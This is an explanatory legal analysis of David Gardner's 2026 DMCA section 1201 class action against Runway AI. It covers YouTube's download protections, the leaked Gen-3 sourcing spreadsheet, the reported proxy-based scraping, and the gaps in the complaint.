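# David Gardner's lawsuit against Runway AI over YouTube videos used for training

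## How YouTube delivers video and what US law says about digital locks

On 23 February 2026 David Vance Gardner, who lives in Los Angeles County and publishes his own videos on YouTube, sued Runway AI in federal court in Los Angeles. Runway, a New York company, sells access to generative AI software that makes video and images from users' prompts. According to Gardner's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), Runway got past YouTube's protections, downloaded creators' videos without their consent and trained its system on them.

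Gardner's main claim against Runway rests on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law. Section 1201 forbids bypassing the technological locks on copyrighted works. He also claims unfair competition and unjust enrichment, but not copyright infringement. Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* (2026) counts more than twenty suits by May 2026 that apply section 1201 to the automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data. The chances of such a suit depend a good deal on how YouTube sends video from its servers to a viewer's screen.

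### Streaming and saved files

Anyone can watch most YouTube videos for free, usually with advertisements. YouTube streams them, which means its servers send the data to a player on the page that shows the video as the data arrives. The viewer gets no file to keep. Gardner argues that streaming gives temporary access, while downloading leaves a durable copy that its holder can use and share without YouTube, and he treats this difference as central. A company needs a durable copy to train a video model.

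YouTube's paid Premium plan includes a download feature, but downloaded videos play only inside the YouTube app and for at most 29 days offline. Subscribers also cannot move the file to another device, according to Ted Entertainment's *Class Action Complaint* (2026), which the media company behind the h3h3 Productions channel filed against OpenAI together with two makers of golf videos. The download button on the player page does nothing for people without Premium.

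YouTube's terms of service forbid automated access and unauthorised downloading, and the licence that creators grant to other users covers only viewing through YouTube. Violating these terms is a breach of contract, but section 1201 concerns breaking digital locks. The creators therefore need to identify a technological measure, meaning a technical means of protecting a work, and they most often cite YouTube's "rolling cipher".

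### The rolling cipher

YouTube keeps two web addresses for each video. The page address appears in the browser and leads to the page with the player. The file address, which the viewer does not see, leads to the video file. According to *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026), the record companies suing Suno, a maker of AI-generated music, allege that YouTube encrypts the file address with an algorithm that changes periodically. Saylor is the federal judge in Massachusetts hearing that case.

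According to Ted Entertainment, the data that YouTube sends to a browser includes a scrambled signature, which code in YouTube's official player must transform to produce a valid request for the file. Without this transformation, the server does not deliver the video. The creators' later brief, Ted Entertainment's *Plaintiffs' Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Plaintiffs' Class Action Complaint* (2026), compares the cipher to a lock that keeps changing its combination. Ordinary viewers do not notice the transformation because the player does it in the background.

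This is the plaintiffs' account, and people who make or use download tools describe the same system differently. Yout, whose service saves copies of online videos, asked a court in Connecticut to declare that it was not breaking section 1201. According to Underhill's (2022) *Ruling on Defendant's Motion to Dismiss*, Yout argued that YouTube does not encrypt its videos, and that any browser can read the program YouTube sends, work out the signature value and return it to start the stream, with no password or secret key. In both accounts, software has to compute a value before the video arrives. The dispute is over whether that computation is a lock or just the ordinary way a web video starts playing.

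The cipher is also not the only candidate. Ted Entertainment lists four more measures:

- blocking or slowing internet addresses that send too many requests
- file addresses that expire with the viewing session
- CAPTCHA tests, which ask a visitor to prove they are human
- tokens showing that a request came from an approved player

Gardner does not name any of these, or the cipher, in his complaint. He refers more generally to streaming-only access and controls that stop regular users from downloading directly.

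### What section 1201 forbids

Congress wanted copyright owners to put their works online and thought fear of piracy was holding them back, so it legally protected digital locks as well as the works themselves. A House committee compared breaking such a lock to breaking into a locked room to get a copy of a book.

Under the central rule, section 1201(a)(1)(A) as published by the US Copyright Office, no one may "circumvent a technological measure that effectively controls access to a work" under copyright. Lawyers call such a measure an access control. The rule's scope depends mostly on two definitions.

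To "circumvent" means to descramble a scrambled work, to decrypt an encrypted one, "or otherwise to avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair a technological measure", in each case without the copyright owner's authority. The US Copyright Office's *A Legal Overview of Section 1201* (2026) gives the examples of decrypting a Blu-ray disc to play it on an unauthorised device and bypassing the password protection on a music service. Using someone else's password may not count as circumvention. Saylor cites a New York case in which a company entered a rival's website with a third party's password. The court found no circumvention because the company, though it lacked permission, had entered the password in the normal way.

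A measure "effectively controls access" if, in the ordinary course of its operation, it "requires the application of information, or a process or a treatment", with the copyright owner's authority, before anyone can gain access to the work. Ted Entertainment relies on a decision of the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court whose rulings bind the Los Angeles court, that a measure need not be strong as long as it provides some degree of control. Yout argued that the copyright owner must install the measure, but Underhill rejected the argument because the statute contains no such condition. This matters to Gardner because YouTube runs the locks.

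Section 1201 also contains two bans on dealing in tools, which lawyers call trafficking. Section 1201(a)(2) covers tools for defeating access controls. Section 1201(b)(1) covers tools for defeating copy controls, which are measures that protect one of the copyright owner's rights, most often the right to make copies. Both bans reach anyone who makes, imports, offers or provides a tool that meets any one of these tests:

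- its maker designed or produced it primarily for circumvention
- it has only limited commercially significant use apart from circumvention
- the seller knowingly markets it for circumvention

Congress banned the act of getting past an access control, but not the act of getting past a copy control.

| | Getting past it | Dealing in tools to get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Access control | Forbidden, (a)(1)(A) | Forbidden, (a)(2) |
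| Copy control | Not forbidden by section 1201 | Forbidden, (b)(1) |

Suppose a film-maker puts the same short film on a subscription site and a free site. The subscription site encrypts the film and gives the key only to its members' players. The free site lets everybody watch but has a setting that stops the player from saving. A downloader who is not a member uses somebody else's software to decrypt the film on the subscription site and to switch off the no-save setting on the free site, and she saves both copies. She is liable under section 1201(a)(1)(A) for the copy from the subscription site because she broke an access control. Section 1201 gives the film-maker no claim against her for the copy from the free site, but he could sue her for infringement or sue whoever supplied the software.

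YouTube resembles the free site in that anyone may watch, and the subscription site in that the player must process a code before the video loads. Suno argues that this cipher controls copying, while the creators argue that it controls access because every playback passes through it. A single measure can do both, and the Copyright Office gives the protection on DVDs as an example. In 2026, several judges have let claims about the cipher proceed without finally deciding which kind of control it is. If a company only downloaded videos and never dealt in circumvention tools, whether it violated section 1201 depends on whether the cipher controls access.

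According to Ted Entertainment, a court in an earlier criminal case about e-book software explained that Congress did not ban the act of defeating use restrictions, partly to protect people who had lawfully acquired a work and wanted to make fair use of it. But treating use restrictions and access controls differently also gives copyright owners a reason to prefer locks that count as access controls. The law scholar Reese discussed this concern about locks that both control access and restrict use in *Will Merging Access Controls and Rights Controls Undermine the Structure of Anticircumvention*, long before anyone was scraping video (collecting it in bulk with automated tools) to train AI.

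### Why creators sue over the lock

Most YouTube creators would have trouble suing for infringement when a company copies their videos without permission. Copyright arises automatically when somebody records an original work, but the owner of an American work must register it with the Copyright Office before suing for infringement, and Ted Entertainment states that most YouTube videos are unregistered. Section 1203 provides a separate right to sue over violations of section 1201, open to "any person injured by a violation". The creators cite federal decisions in California to argue that the registration rule does not apply to such a claim. Avoiding the rule helps a creator with a back catalogue of unregistered videos, and it helps even more when the plaintiff wants to represent creators in general, since a suit limited to registered works would leave most of them out.

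Money also attracts plaintiffs to these claims. *DMCA strikes yet again*, a post on Chat GPT Is Eating the World, a blog that tracks AI copyright suits, cites both the lack of a registration requirement and the DMCA's own statutory damages, which a plaintiff can recover without proving a financial loss. Under section 1203, a plaintiff may choose statutory damages instead of actual losses and the defendant's profits, and the court awards between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention. This option helps creators, who would struggle to prove how much value a video lost because a model trained on it.

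When copyright owners sue AI companies over training, the defence the companies rely on most is fair use, which allows some copying without permission for purposes such as criticism, teaching or research. A court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and the effect on the work's market. The creators hope to keep fair use out of their cases altogether. They cite section 1201(c)(1), under which nothing in the section affects "defenses to copyright infringement, including fair use". They read this as preserving fair use as a defence to infringement without making it a defence to circumvention. They also argue that Congress dealt with legitimate reasons for breaking a lock separately, by writing exemptions into the statute for activities such as encryption research and security testing, and by letting the Librarian of Congress grant temporary exemptions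 every three years.

OpenAI has called this an attempt to "evade the fair use inquiry" by presenting a complaint about copying as one about circumvention. The charge has some merit, at least as a description of motive, because the creators object to the training and rely on the digital lock to get into court. But a plaintiff may choose the claim that suits the facts, and the creators' motive does not settle the legal question of whether fair use can excuse circumvention.

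Suing under section 1201 rather than for infringement has two disadvantages for a creator. In an infringement suit, a creator with a registered video would have to prove ownership and copying, and the defendant would then have to justify the copying. Under section 1201, the creator must prove how YouTube's system works and how the defendant's software handled it, and YouTube and the defendant hold that information. The claim also covers only how the defendant obtained the files. If Runway had received the same videos from someone else without breaking any lock itself, section 1201(a)(1)(A) would give Gardner little basis for a claim, however much Runway trained on them.

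### What an early ruling decides

Gardner's suit is a proposed class action. He is suing for himself and asking to represent everyone in the United States whose YouTube videos Runway extracted in the same way, a group he says numbers more than a million. He is the only plaintiff until a court certifies the class, which means agreeing that he may represent these people.

Most of the rulings so far in suits of this kind answer a motion to dismiss, which is a defendant's request to end a case early. The judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour and decides whether the claim is plausible. For a claim under section 1201(a)(1), the plaintiff must plausibly allege that the defendant circumvented a technological measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The bar is fairly low. As Underhill notes, quoting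 the Supreme Court, a well-pleaded complaint may go ahead even if the judge thinks actual proof is improbable.

A plaintiff who survives the motion has therefore shown that the law could support the claim, but has not yet proved what happened. Saylor applied the same test in August 2026 when he let the record companies add a section 1201 claim against Suno. He inferred from their allegations that YouTube's player must unscramble the file address to play a video, but left that question for later evidence. He also left open whether the download tools use a key that YouTube issues, bypass the cipher altogether, or do something in between. In a parallel suit against Uncharted Labs, another AI music company, the judge also refused to dismiss but allowed the company to renew its copy-control argument on a fuller record, according to the law firm Loeb & Loeb's summary, *UMG Records v. Uncharted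 Labs, Inc*.

A claim that survives proceeds to discovery, the stage at which each side must answer the other's questions and hand over documents. Discovery can produce valuable evidence, as it did in the Suno case. The record companies had originally sued only for infringement. During discovery they asked Suno how it had acquired its training data, and in May 2025 Suno replied that it had downloaded audio files from YouTube with open-source tools. Gardner had no such answer from Runway when he filed, and based his claim that Runway took videos from YouTube on news reports and what a former employee had told a journalist.

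## What is known about Runway's use of YouTube videos

Gardner's suit relies on two journalistic investigations. 404 Media, a technology news site, published the first in July 2024, and The Atlantic published the second in September 2025. Both connect YouTube videos to Gen-3, a video model that Runway released in June 2024. They give good evidence that Runway planned to collect videos from thousands of YouTube channels, but much weaker evidence of which files it downloaded, how it obtained them and which ones it used for training.

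### The company

Cristóbal Valenzuela started Runway in 2018 with two other graduates of a media arts programme at New York University, according to The Ankler's *'What's Ethical AI?'*. One co-founder, Anastasis Germanidis, is now co-chief executive, according to Journal du Net's *Les modèles de Runway seront extrêmement utiles en robotique* (2026). The company's customers include film studios such as Lionsgate. Runway's *Building Real-World Intelligence* reports that more than 60 million people use its creative software.

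The company has grown quickly since it built Gen-3. In 2023 it raised $141 million from investors including Google and Nvidia, at a valuation of $1.5 billion. In February 2026, thirteen days before Gardner sued, it announced another $315 million at a valuation of $5.3 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Video Startup Runway Valued at $5.3 Billion With New Funding* (2026). Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Runway's annual recurring revenue (its current subscription income projected over a year) reached $200 million in August 2026, up from $96 million at the end of 2025. TMTPost's *Runway ARR 突破 2 亿美元* puts the figure above $200 million and reports that more than $40 million of it was added in the second quarter.

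Not all of this income comes from video models that Runway trained. Runway's *Product Updates & Changelog* shows that subscribers can also use models from other companies, such as Kling and Ideogram. Runway also sells simulations for testing robots' control software, and in September 2026 it previewed GWM Worlds 2, which generates an explorable scene in real time. The two investigations concern only Gen-3, so they are not evidence of what Runway used to train these later models.

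### The leaked spreadsheet

Samantha Cole broke the story on 25 July 2024 in 404 Media's *AI Video Generator Runway Trained on Thousands of YouTube Videos Without Permission*. Gardner cites the email edition, which 404 Media titled "Runway Ripped Off YouTube Creators". A former Runway employee had given the site an internal spreadsheet called "Video sourcing – Jupiter" (Jupiter was the codename for Gen-3). 404 Media put a copy online with employees' names removed.

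The spreadsheet has several parts:

- a list of more than 3,900 YouTube channels, with hashtags describing what each one shows
- a tab named "high_camera_movement", with more than 177 YouTube accounts
- a list of keywords such as "astronaut", "fairy" and "rainbow", with notes on whether staff had found good footage for each
- a tab named "Non-YouTube Source", with 14 links to places such as film piracy sites and an unauthorised archive of Studio Ghibli films

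VentureBeat counted the channels and accounts in the first two parts, and Engadget's *AI video startup Runway reportedly trained on 'thousands' of YouTube videos* describes the other two. The channels belong to large companies, such as Disney, Netflix and Sony, and to individual creators, such as the technology reviewer Marques Brownlee and the film-maker Casey Neistat. PetaPixel's *Runway Trained Its Video AI By Scraping Popular Photography YouTubers* (2024) reports that dozens of them are photography channels.

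The notes suggest that staff chose footage for what it could teach a model. They marked a channel about the game engine Unreal Engine and a fan page for the game Call of Duty as good sources of fast movement. Nieman Lab (2025), which covers the news industry, looked at the entries for news publishers. The Wall Street Journal's entry covers 27,000 videos and mentions "lot of graphics", while the Washington Post's covers 21,000 and mentions newscasters and "plenty of b-roll" (background footage). Staff tagged 22,000 CNET videos "using a laptop", hundreds of New York Times cooking videos "scrambling eggs", and 35,000 Good Morning America videos "gargling". Nieman Lab interprets "gargling" as jargon for shallow imitation by a model, but given the other two tags, it looks more like an action that somebody wanted footage of.

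The total number of videos is less clear than the number of channels. TweakTown's *Runway busted stealing 100,000+ YouTube videos for AI training* gives a minimum, and the entries for the Journal, the Post, CNET and Good Morning America alone add up to 105,000. 80 Level, a site for game artists, refers to hundreds of thousands. All of these figures count videos that staff listed, and Runway may have downloaded fewer.

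The document could also be fake, a possibility 80 Level raised while pointing out that a hoaxer would have had to compile thousands of channels. VentureBeat asked Runway whether the spreadsheet was genuine but had no answer by publication. A hoax seems unlikely given the amount of working detail, and Valenzuela did not dispute the report when an interviewer asked him about it in 2025. If the spreadsheet is genuine, it is strong evidence that Runway staff systematically searched YouTube for training material and recorded which channels they wanted.

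The spreadsheet is weaker evidence that Runway used the videos. 404 Media said it could not confirm that Runway had trained Gen-3 on every video listed. Runway might have filtered some out later or never downloaded them. A creator who finds their channel on the list therefore has good reason to suspect Runway of copying its videos, but still has to show that Runway copied at least one of them.

### How Runway is said to have downloaded the videos

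The evidence that Runway downloaded the videos comes mainly from the former employee, who told 404 Media that staff across the company had helped compile the list by looking for good footage for the new model. According to the former employee, Runway then fed the list to a large web crawler, a program that visits web pages automatically. The crawler downloaded every video from every listed channel, "using proxies to avoid getting blocked by Google". A proxy is a server that passes on someone else's requests, so that they appear to come from its own internet address. By spreading its requests over many proxies, a company can download a great deal without any single address attracting attention.

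This account helps Gardner because it describes actual downloading, while the spreadsheet shows only a plan. It also suggests that people at Runway expected Google to stop them if it noticed, which would make it hard for Runway to argue that it thought YouTube allowed the downloads.

But the account fits some of the technological measures that creators cite better than others. Proxies get around the blocking of busy internet addresses, which is one of the four additional measures in Ted Entertainment's complaint against OpenAI, but they do not get around the rolling cipher. A crawler that saved files from YouTube would have needed to produce a valid file address, and on the creators' theory that step is the circumvention. The former employee's quoted remarks do not describe this step, though one could infer it if Runway ended up with files. Runway might instead have recorded videos as they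 played, but this would have been a slow way to copy whole channels, and the description of a crawler that downloaded everything fits direct downloading better.

The source is also anonymous and spoke to a journalist, not to a court. Such a source is enough for a complaint, but at trial Gardner would normally need testimony from someone who saw the crawler running, or Runway's own code and download logs. He may get such records through discovery. Other creators may too, because a federal judge in New York has refused to dismiss a similar proposed class action against the company, according to Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says*.

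### Testing Gen-3 with creators' names

404 Media also tested whether Gen-3 had learned from the listed channels. Its reporters entered prompts naming YouTubers from the spreadsheet and compared the results with the real videos. One prompt was "Youtuber Benjamin Hardman in the style of his travel videos". Hardman makes films about photography expeditions in Iceland, and Gen-3 produced a man who looked much like him, holding a camera in an icy landscape.

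The test is based on the idea that a model can connect a name with a face and a style only if its training data connected them. The reporters also entered the same names into Gen-2, Runway's previous model, and got unrelated results such as generic men in suits. Coincidence is therefore an unlikely explanation, because if the name "Benjamin Hardman" simply suggested a bearded man in the snow, Gen-2 might have produced something similar.

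Even so, the test cannot show where Runway got the material. ETCentric's *Runway's Gen-3 Alpha Creates AI Videos Up to 10-Seconds* reports that Runway described Gen-3 as "trained jointly on videos and images". Photographs of popular YouTubers appear all over the web, and Gen-3 could have learned a face from captioned photographs or from clips reposted on another site. Gen-3 was also more capable than Gen-2, and might have rendered people more accurately even from similar data. The test works best for famous people, whose names appear next to their faces many times. A model could train on every video from a small channel and still produce nothing recognisable when prompted with the owner's name.

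After 404 Media asked Runway about these results, the tool stopped generating the YouTubers' likenesses. Engadget suggests that the resemblances could be a "damning confirmation" that Runway had used the data. The blocking is little further evidence of this, because a company worried about complaints from recognisable people would have reason to block their names wherever the pictures came from.

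### The Atlantic's datasets and the figure of 15 million

The second investigation, by Alex Reisner of The Atlantic, covered the whole industry. Reisner, a reporter, studied the datasets that developers and researchers use to train video models, which often omit video titles and creators' names. According to Tubefilter's *AI is trained on YouTube videos* (2025), he extracted the unique identifiers that remained and looked them up on YouTube to find the original videos. The Atlantic then published a search tool that lets creators check for their own channels.

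Reisner found more than 15.8 million videos from over 2 million channels in at least 13 datasets from AI developers, universities and research organisations, according to a digest of The Atlantic's *At Least 15 Million YouTube Videos Have Been Snatched by AI Companies*. One of these datasets is Runway Gen-3. Microsoft's research lab in Beijing assembled another, HD-VILA-100M, which Meta, Tencent, ByteDance and Snap later used in their own research. Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, compiled a third, YT-Temporal-180M. Nieman Lab reports that it has been downloaded more than 1,450 times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

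Gardner alleges that "companies including Defendant Runway AI" scraped 15 million videos from YouTube. That figure is a total for many datasets, some of them compiled by academics, and does not show how many videos Runway took. A reader could easily mistake it for Runway's own total, and the allegation also attributes to companies some videos that universities collected.

The public evidence about Runway suggests a much smaller class than Gardner's estimate of more than a million members. His estimate would be plausible if Runway had copied videos from most of the 2 million channels in Reisner's total, but the leaked spreadsheet lists fewer than 4,000. The class could be larger than the spreadsheet suggests, because some channels have several rights-holders and Runway may have used sources that nobody has leaked.

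Nieman Lab searched The Atlantic's database and found 11,604 videos from The New York Times' main YouTube channel across 11 datasets. More than 8,000 of them were in the Runway Gen-3 dataset, including an interview with Barack Obama and an investigation into the Hong Kong protests. The Times told Nieman Lab that it had not authorised anyone to train AI on its YouTube videos. Nieman Lab found no reports of licensing deals between Runway and the many news publishers in the dataset.

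Nieman Lab says Runway compiled this dataset itself. That would make it harder for the company to argue that someone else did any circumventing, though it could still say a contractor did the downloading.

The Atlantic's findings identify individual videos, while 404 Media's spreadsheet mostly lists channels, so Gardner can search for particular titles. But Nieman Lab does not explain how The Atlantic obtained the Runway dataset. If it derives from the document that 404 Media had already published, both investigations depend on the same leak and do not corroborate each other. beSpacific's *Search Millions of YouTube Videos Used to Train Generative AI* (2025) reproduces a warning from The Atlantic's search tool that a video's presence in a dataset does not mean a company trained on it, because developers may leave videos out when they build their products. Nieman Lab repeats this caution for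 Gen-3 specifically.

### Runway's public statements

Runway has neither confirmed nor denied training on YouTube in its public comments. In June 2024, before the leak, TechCrunch asked Germanidis where Gen-3's training data came from. He answered that an in-house research team oversaw training and used "curated, internal datasets". *Runway CEO says Hollywood should embrace AI, not fear it* (Kahn, 2024) reports that Runway also described the data as a proprietary mixture of publicly available and private material. Publicly available material could mean YouTube videos, which anyone can watch, or footage that its owners had released for free use. The description also doesn't specify how Runway obtained the material.

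After the leak, Runway did not respond to questions from 404 Media, PetaPixel or Engadget. The journalist Nilay Patel interviewed Valenzuela at a live event in New York, which The Verge released as a podcast in June 2025 under the title *Runway CEO Cris Valenzuela wants Hollywood to embrace AI video*. Patel said that Runway had trained on YouTube channels. Valenzuela replied that the company used a variety of datasets and added, "We don't disclose how we train our models". When Patel asked again, Valenzuela mentioned agreements and partnerships with other companies, called the field very competitive and said that Runway would probably never disclose this.

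Gardner's complaint mentions that Runway's chief executive refused to disclose which videos the company used. His refusal is not an admission. Companies do keep their training methods from competitors, and Runway also had a legal reason for caution because visual artists were already suing it over training data. But he did not deny the report when he had an easy opportunity to do so.

Valenzuela was more willing to defend training in general. He told Patel that Runway's models are not databases and do not store the videos they learn from. He compared them to students who pick up patterns and make something new, and to a camera, whose user is responsible for what it films. VentureBeat's reporter argued similarly on the day of the leak that scraping and training are legal because Google won the right to copy and index the web for search. These arguments could help Runway in an infringement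 suit, where a court would consider the purpose of the copying and what it produced. They are much less useful against Gardner's main claim, which concerns how Runway got the files.

### Google's position

Neal Mohan, the chief executive of Google-owned YouTube, told Bloomberg in April 2024 that the platform's terms do not allow anyone to download transcripts or "video bits", and called doing so "a clear violation of our terms of service". He spoke three months before the Runway leak, so this was not a finding about Runway. When Engadget asked about the leak in July, YouTube spokesperson Jack Malon said the company's earlier comments still stood. Google has therefore said that downloading of the kind 404 Media described would break YouTube's rules, but not that Runway did it. Mohan also did not address whether such a downloader gets past an access control.

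Google is an investor in Runway and also competes with it through its own video model, Veo 3. Valenzuela confirmed to Patel that Runway runs on Google's cloud computing service. Google trained Veo 3 partly on YouTube videos, according to a CNBC report that Nieman Lab cites. YouTube's rules allow Google to do this but forbid others from doing it.

*YouTuber sues Runway AI in latest copyright class action over AI training* (Brittain, 2026) reports that Google is not a party to Gardner's suit and did not immediately comment on it. Google may still hold some of the best evidence, because YouTube's servers received any requests Runway's crawler sent. If Google has kept the logs, they could show which files YouTube sent and what kind of software requested them. Gardner or Runway would have to subpoena those records. If the former employee is right about the proxies, Google might struggle to tell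 which requests came from Runway.

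## Gardner's complaint, claim by claim

Gardner filed his complaint without server logs or sworn testimony about Runway's crawler. The complaint is 14 pages long, including the cover, and about half of its factual paragraphs describe YouTube, not Runway. Law360's docket page, *David Vance Gardner v. Runway AI, Inc* (2026), lists the case as 2:26-cv-01941 in the Central District of California, before Judge Dolly M. Gee.

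Gardner brings one federal claim, under section 1201(a), and two under state law. The first state claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is for unjust enrichment, which requires someone to give back a benefit that it would be unfair to keep. All three claims rest on the allegation that Runway downloaded creators' videos, which YouTube let people watch but not download.

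### Streaming and the terms of service

Gardner describes YouTube as a place for viewing videos, where users receive a right "of access, not possession". Creators keep their copyright when they upload, and YouTube shows the video to the public without giving them the underlying file.

That phrase is risky for Gardner because section 1201(a) protects access to a work. If every visitor already has access, Runway can reply that all it did without permission was make copies, and section 1201 does not forbid getting past a copy control. Gardner answers that a downloader reaches a file that YouTube withholds from the public and that viewers never reach. For his claim to succeed, the court would have to treat reaching the file as a different kind of access from watching the video.

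Gardner also relies on YouTube's terms of service. His longest quotation, which matches YouTube's *Terms of Service* (2023) word for word, is the rule against downloading or reproducing content unless the service authorises it, or YouTube and any relevant rights-holders agree in writing. His account of the ban on automated access omits the exceptions for anyone with YouTube's written permission and for public search engines that follow its robots.txt file, which lists the parts of a site that crawlers should avoid. The omission probably does not matter, because Runway is not a public search engine and there is no public sign that YouTube gave it permission.

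He also leaves out the rule that might have helped him most, YouTube's separate ban on circumventing its security features or features that "prevent or restrict the copying or other use of Content". Quoting it would have supported an allegation that YouTube has technical protections as well as rules. But Runway would have pointed to the word "copying" to argue that those protections are copy controls.

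Gardner alleges that creators relied on YouTube's terms when deciding to upload. Section 1201 does not require reliance, and YouTube promises creators very little. It provides the service "as is", makes no commitments about the content on it, and disclaims responsibility for losses from unauthorised access.

The terms also give users and YouTube one year to bring any claim related to the service. Gardner sued almost 19 months after 404 Media published its report on Runway. But the terms are an agreement between YouTube and its users, so Runway would have to persuade the court that an outsider can invoke the time limit, which looks difficult.

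### The third-party training setting

YouTube has a setting that lets creators choose whether outside companies may train AI models on their videos. Gardner's description of it matches YouTube's *Your content & third-party training*. The setting is off by default, and creators who turn it on can select particular companies or allow all of them. Runway is one of the companies they can select, according to The Decoder's *YouTube's new controls let creators decide if AI can train*.

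Gardner alleges that YouTube "guaranteed" creators that it required their consent before anyone trained generative AI on their work. He does not mention when YouTube added the setting that lets creators give this consent. Tubefilter's *YouTube will let creators consent to AI training* (2024) reported that YouTube introduced it in December 2024, about six months after Runway released Gen-3, the only Runway model Gardner names. Creators who uploaded videos before the setting existed could not have relied on it, and Runway could not have disregarded it while building Gen-3.

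Nothing in YouTube's description of the setting suggests that it changes how YouTube's servers respond to a request for a file. When a creator opts in, YouTube publishes the permission status of each video through a public data interface and may share the videos with the chosen companies. It warns that it cannot ultimately control what an outside company does. For creators who leave the setting off, YouTube points to the ban on scraping in its terms of service. Gardner can cite the setting as evidence that creators had not consented to training, but it does not help him show that Runway got past a technological measure.

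### The missing lock

Gardner alleges that YouTube's "Terms of Service and other protections constitute 'effective technological measures'". But the statute requires a technological measure, and the terms are a contract, which a scraper can ignore without decrypting, disabling or bypassing anything.

Perplexity's *Motion to Dismiss* (2026) cites several decisions that treat getting through a "digital wall" as circumvention, but not breaking a contractual restriction. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, filed it after the discussion site Reddit sued it over scraped posts. Perplexity was arguing to have the case against it dismissed, but the word "technological" in the statute supports its reading. Stein, a federal judge in New York, went further in *Opinion & Order* (2025), holding that even a robots.txt file, which crawlers read automatically, controls access no more than a "keep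 off the grass" sign does. Terms written for people to read are even less likely to count as an access control.

Gardner would lose little by dropping this argument. Elsewhere he writes that the contractual restrictions work "in tandem" with YouTube's technological measures, which implies that the two are separate. The terms would still be useful as evidence that creators had not authorised Runway to bypass those measures, since bypassing them is circumvention only if done without the copyright owner's authority.

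Apart from the terms, the complaint mentions two things that could count as a lock. The first is "streaming-only access", which describes the service but not a mechanism. A website without a download button does not require anyone to apply "information, or a process or a treatment" before seeing a video. The second is controls that stop regular users from downloading directly. These could include the rolling cipher, but Gardner never mentions it or explains how any control works.

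That omission is a serious weakness even on a motion to dismiss. Stein, quoting the Supreme Court, notes that it is not enough to recite the elements of a claim supported only by conclusory statements. The omission is also surprising because, when Gardner filed, the parties to the lawsuits over AI music were already arguing about whether YouTube has an access control, as Chat GPT Is Eating the World pointed out in *Gardner, YouTube creator, sues Runway AI. Copyright cases hit 84*.

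His account of the circumvention is similarly thin. Gardner cites 404 Media's report and writes that Runway used "downloading software to avoid detection", but he omits the former employee's remark about proxies, the most specific technical detail available to him. In Reddit's suit against Perplexity and the scraping company SerpApi, a judge found circumvention plausible partly because of allegations about proxies and faked browser information, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026). But Reddit had also named the system that the defendants were allegedly evading.

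Gardner also counts each "extraction or use" of a video as a separate violation. Training a model on a video does not itself circumvent an access control, even if Runway bypassed one to get the file. If Runway downloaded a video once and trained five models on it, only the download could violate section 1201(a)(1)(A).

### Gardner's own videos

Gardner says he runs "one or more YouTube channels" and publishes original videos on them. He does not name a channel or video, or say when he uploaded anything. He also does not allege that his work appeared in the leaked Runway spreadsheet or the Gen-3 dataset that The Atlantic made searchable, although he cites The Atlantic's page on that dataset in a footnote.

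Gardner alleges that Runway extracted his works and incorporated them into a model. But the articles he cites support a narrower claim, that Runway took videos from some YouTube creators. The spreadsheet lists only a small fraction of YouTube's channels, and a reader of the complaint can't tell whether Gardner's is one of them.

Gardner can sue under section 1203 only if he was injured himself. If Runway never downloaded his videos, he has no claim under section 1201, even if the former employee's account is entirely true. He would also fall outside the class he hopes to represent. An outsider cannot tell whether the complaint omits these details because his lawyers thought they could wait or because he is not on either list.

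### References to section 1201(b)

In his first claim, Gardner alleges a violation of section 1201(a) only. But the questions he says all class members share include whether Runway violated section 1201(b), which bans dealing in tools that defeat copy controls.

The list misdescribes that ban. One question is whether Runway trafficked in technology for circumventing a measure that "effectively controls access to a work" within the meaning of section 1201(b). That phrase comes from section 1201(a), which has its own trafficking ban. Another question is whether Runway violated section 1201(b) "by circumventing" YouTube's measures, but section 1201(b) does not forbid circumvention.

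The complaint contains no facts to support a trafficking claim either. Gardner alleges that Runway used scraping software to download videos, not that it sold or gave the software to anyone. He might argue that Runway built its own crawler and that section 1201(b) also covers people who "manufacture" a circumvention tool, but that would require facts about who wrote the crawler and what it was for, and he alleges none. As the complaint stands, he cannot fall back on section 1201(b) if a court decides that YouTube's protections only control copying.

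The complaint has other signs of haste. In his list of requested remedies, Gardner asks the court to declare that "Defendant YouTube" circumvented the protections, though the only defendant is Runway. The paragraph numbers jump from 39 to 49 and later start again at 49. He also cites the venue provision of the federal racketeering statute, though he alleges no racketeering. These errors would not decide the case, and an amendment could correct them all.

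### What an amended complaint could fix

Courts often let a plaintiff amend a flawed complaint at least once. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026) still listed Gardner's case in late August 2026, separately from two other suits against Runway.

The complaint's easiest flaw to fix is its failure to describe a technological measure that controls access to the videos. Gardner could describe YouTube's rolling cipher in a few paragraphs, as other creators have done. He could add that YouTube blocks busy internet addresses, which fits the evidence about proxies better than the cipher does. He could also restore the former employee's remark about proxies and remove the terms of service from the list of technological measures.

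Gardner can identify his channels and videos without Runway's help, and The Atlantic's search tool would show whether any of them are in the Gen-3 dataset. A match would connect him to the conduct he describes, though it would not prove that Runway downloaded the video. If there is no match, his lawyers could look for another plaintiff whose videos do appear, or argue that Runway took more than the public lists contain.

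Gardner is much less able to explain how Runway's crawler worked, because Runway has the code. A court does not expect a plaintiff to reproduce that code before discovery. Whether the cipher controls access or only copying depends mainly on how the statute applies to YouTube's system, so more detail about Runway would not settle it.

### The unfair competition claim

Gardner accuses Runway of unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices, the three kinds covered by California's Unfair Competition Law. For the unlawful practice, he argues that if Runway violated section 1201(a), a federal statute, it also violated the California law. This part of the claim therefore fails if his section 1201 theory fails.

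Gardner alleges an unfair practice in a single sentence, asserting that the harm to creators outweighed any usefulness of Runway's conduct. He does not describe the harm or weigh it against anything.

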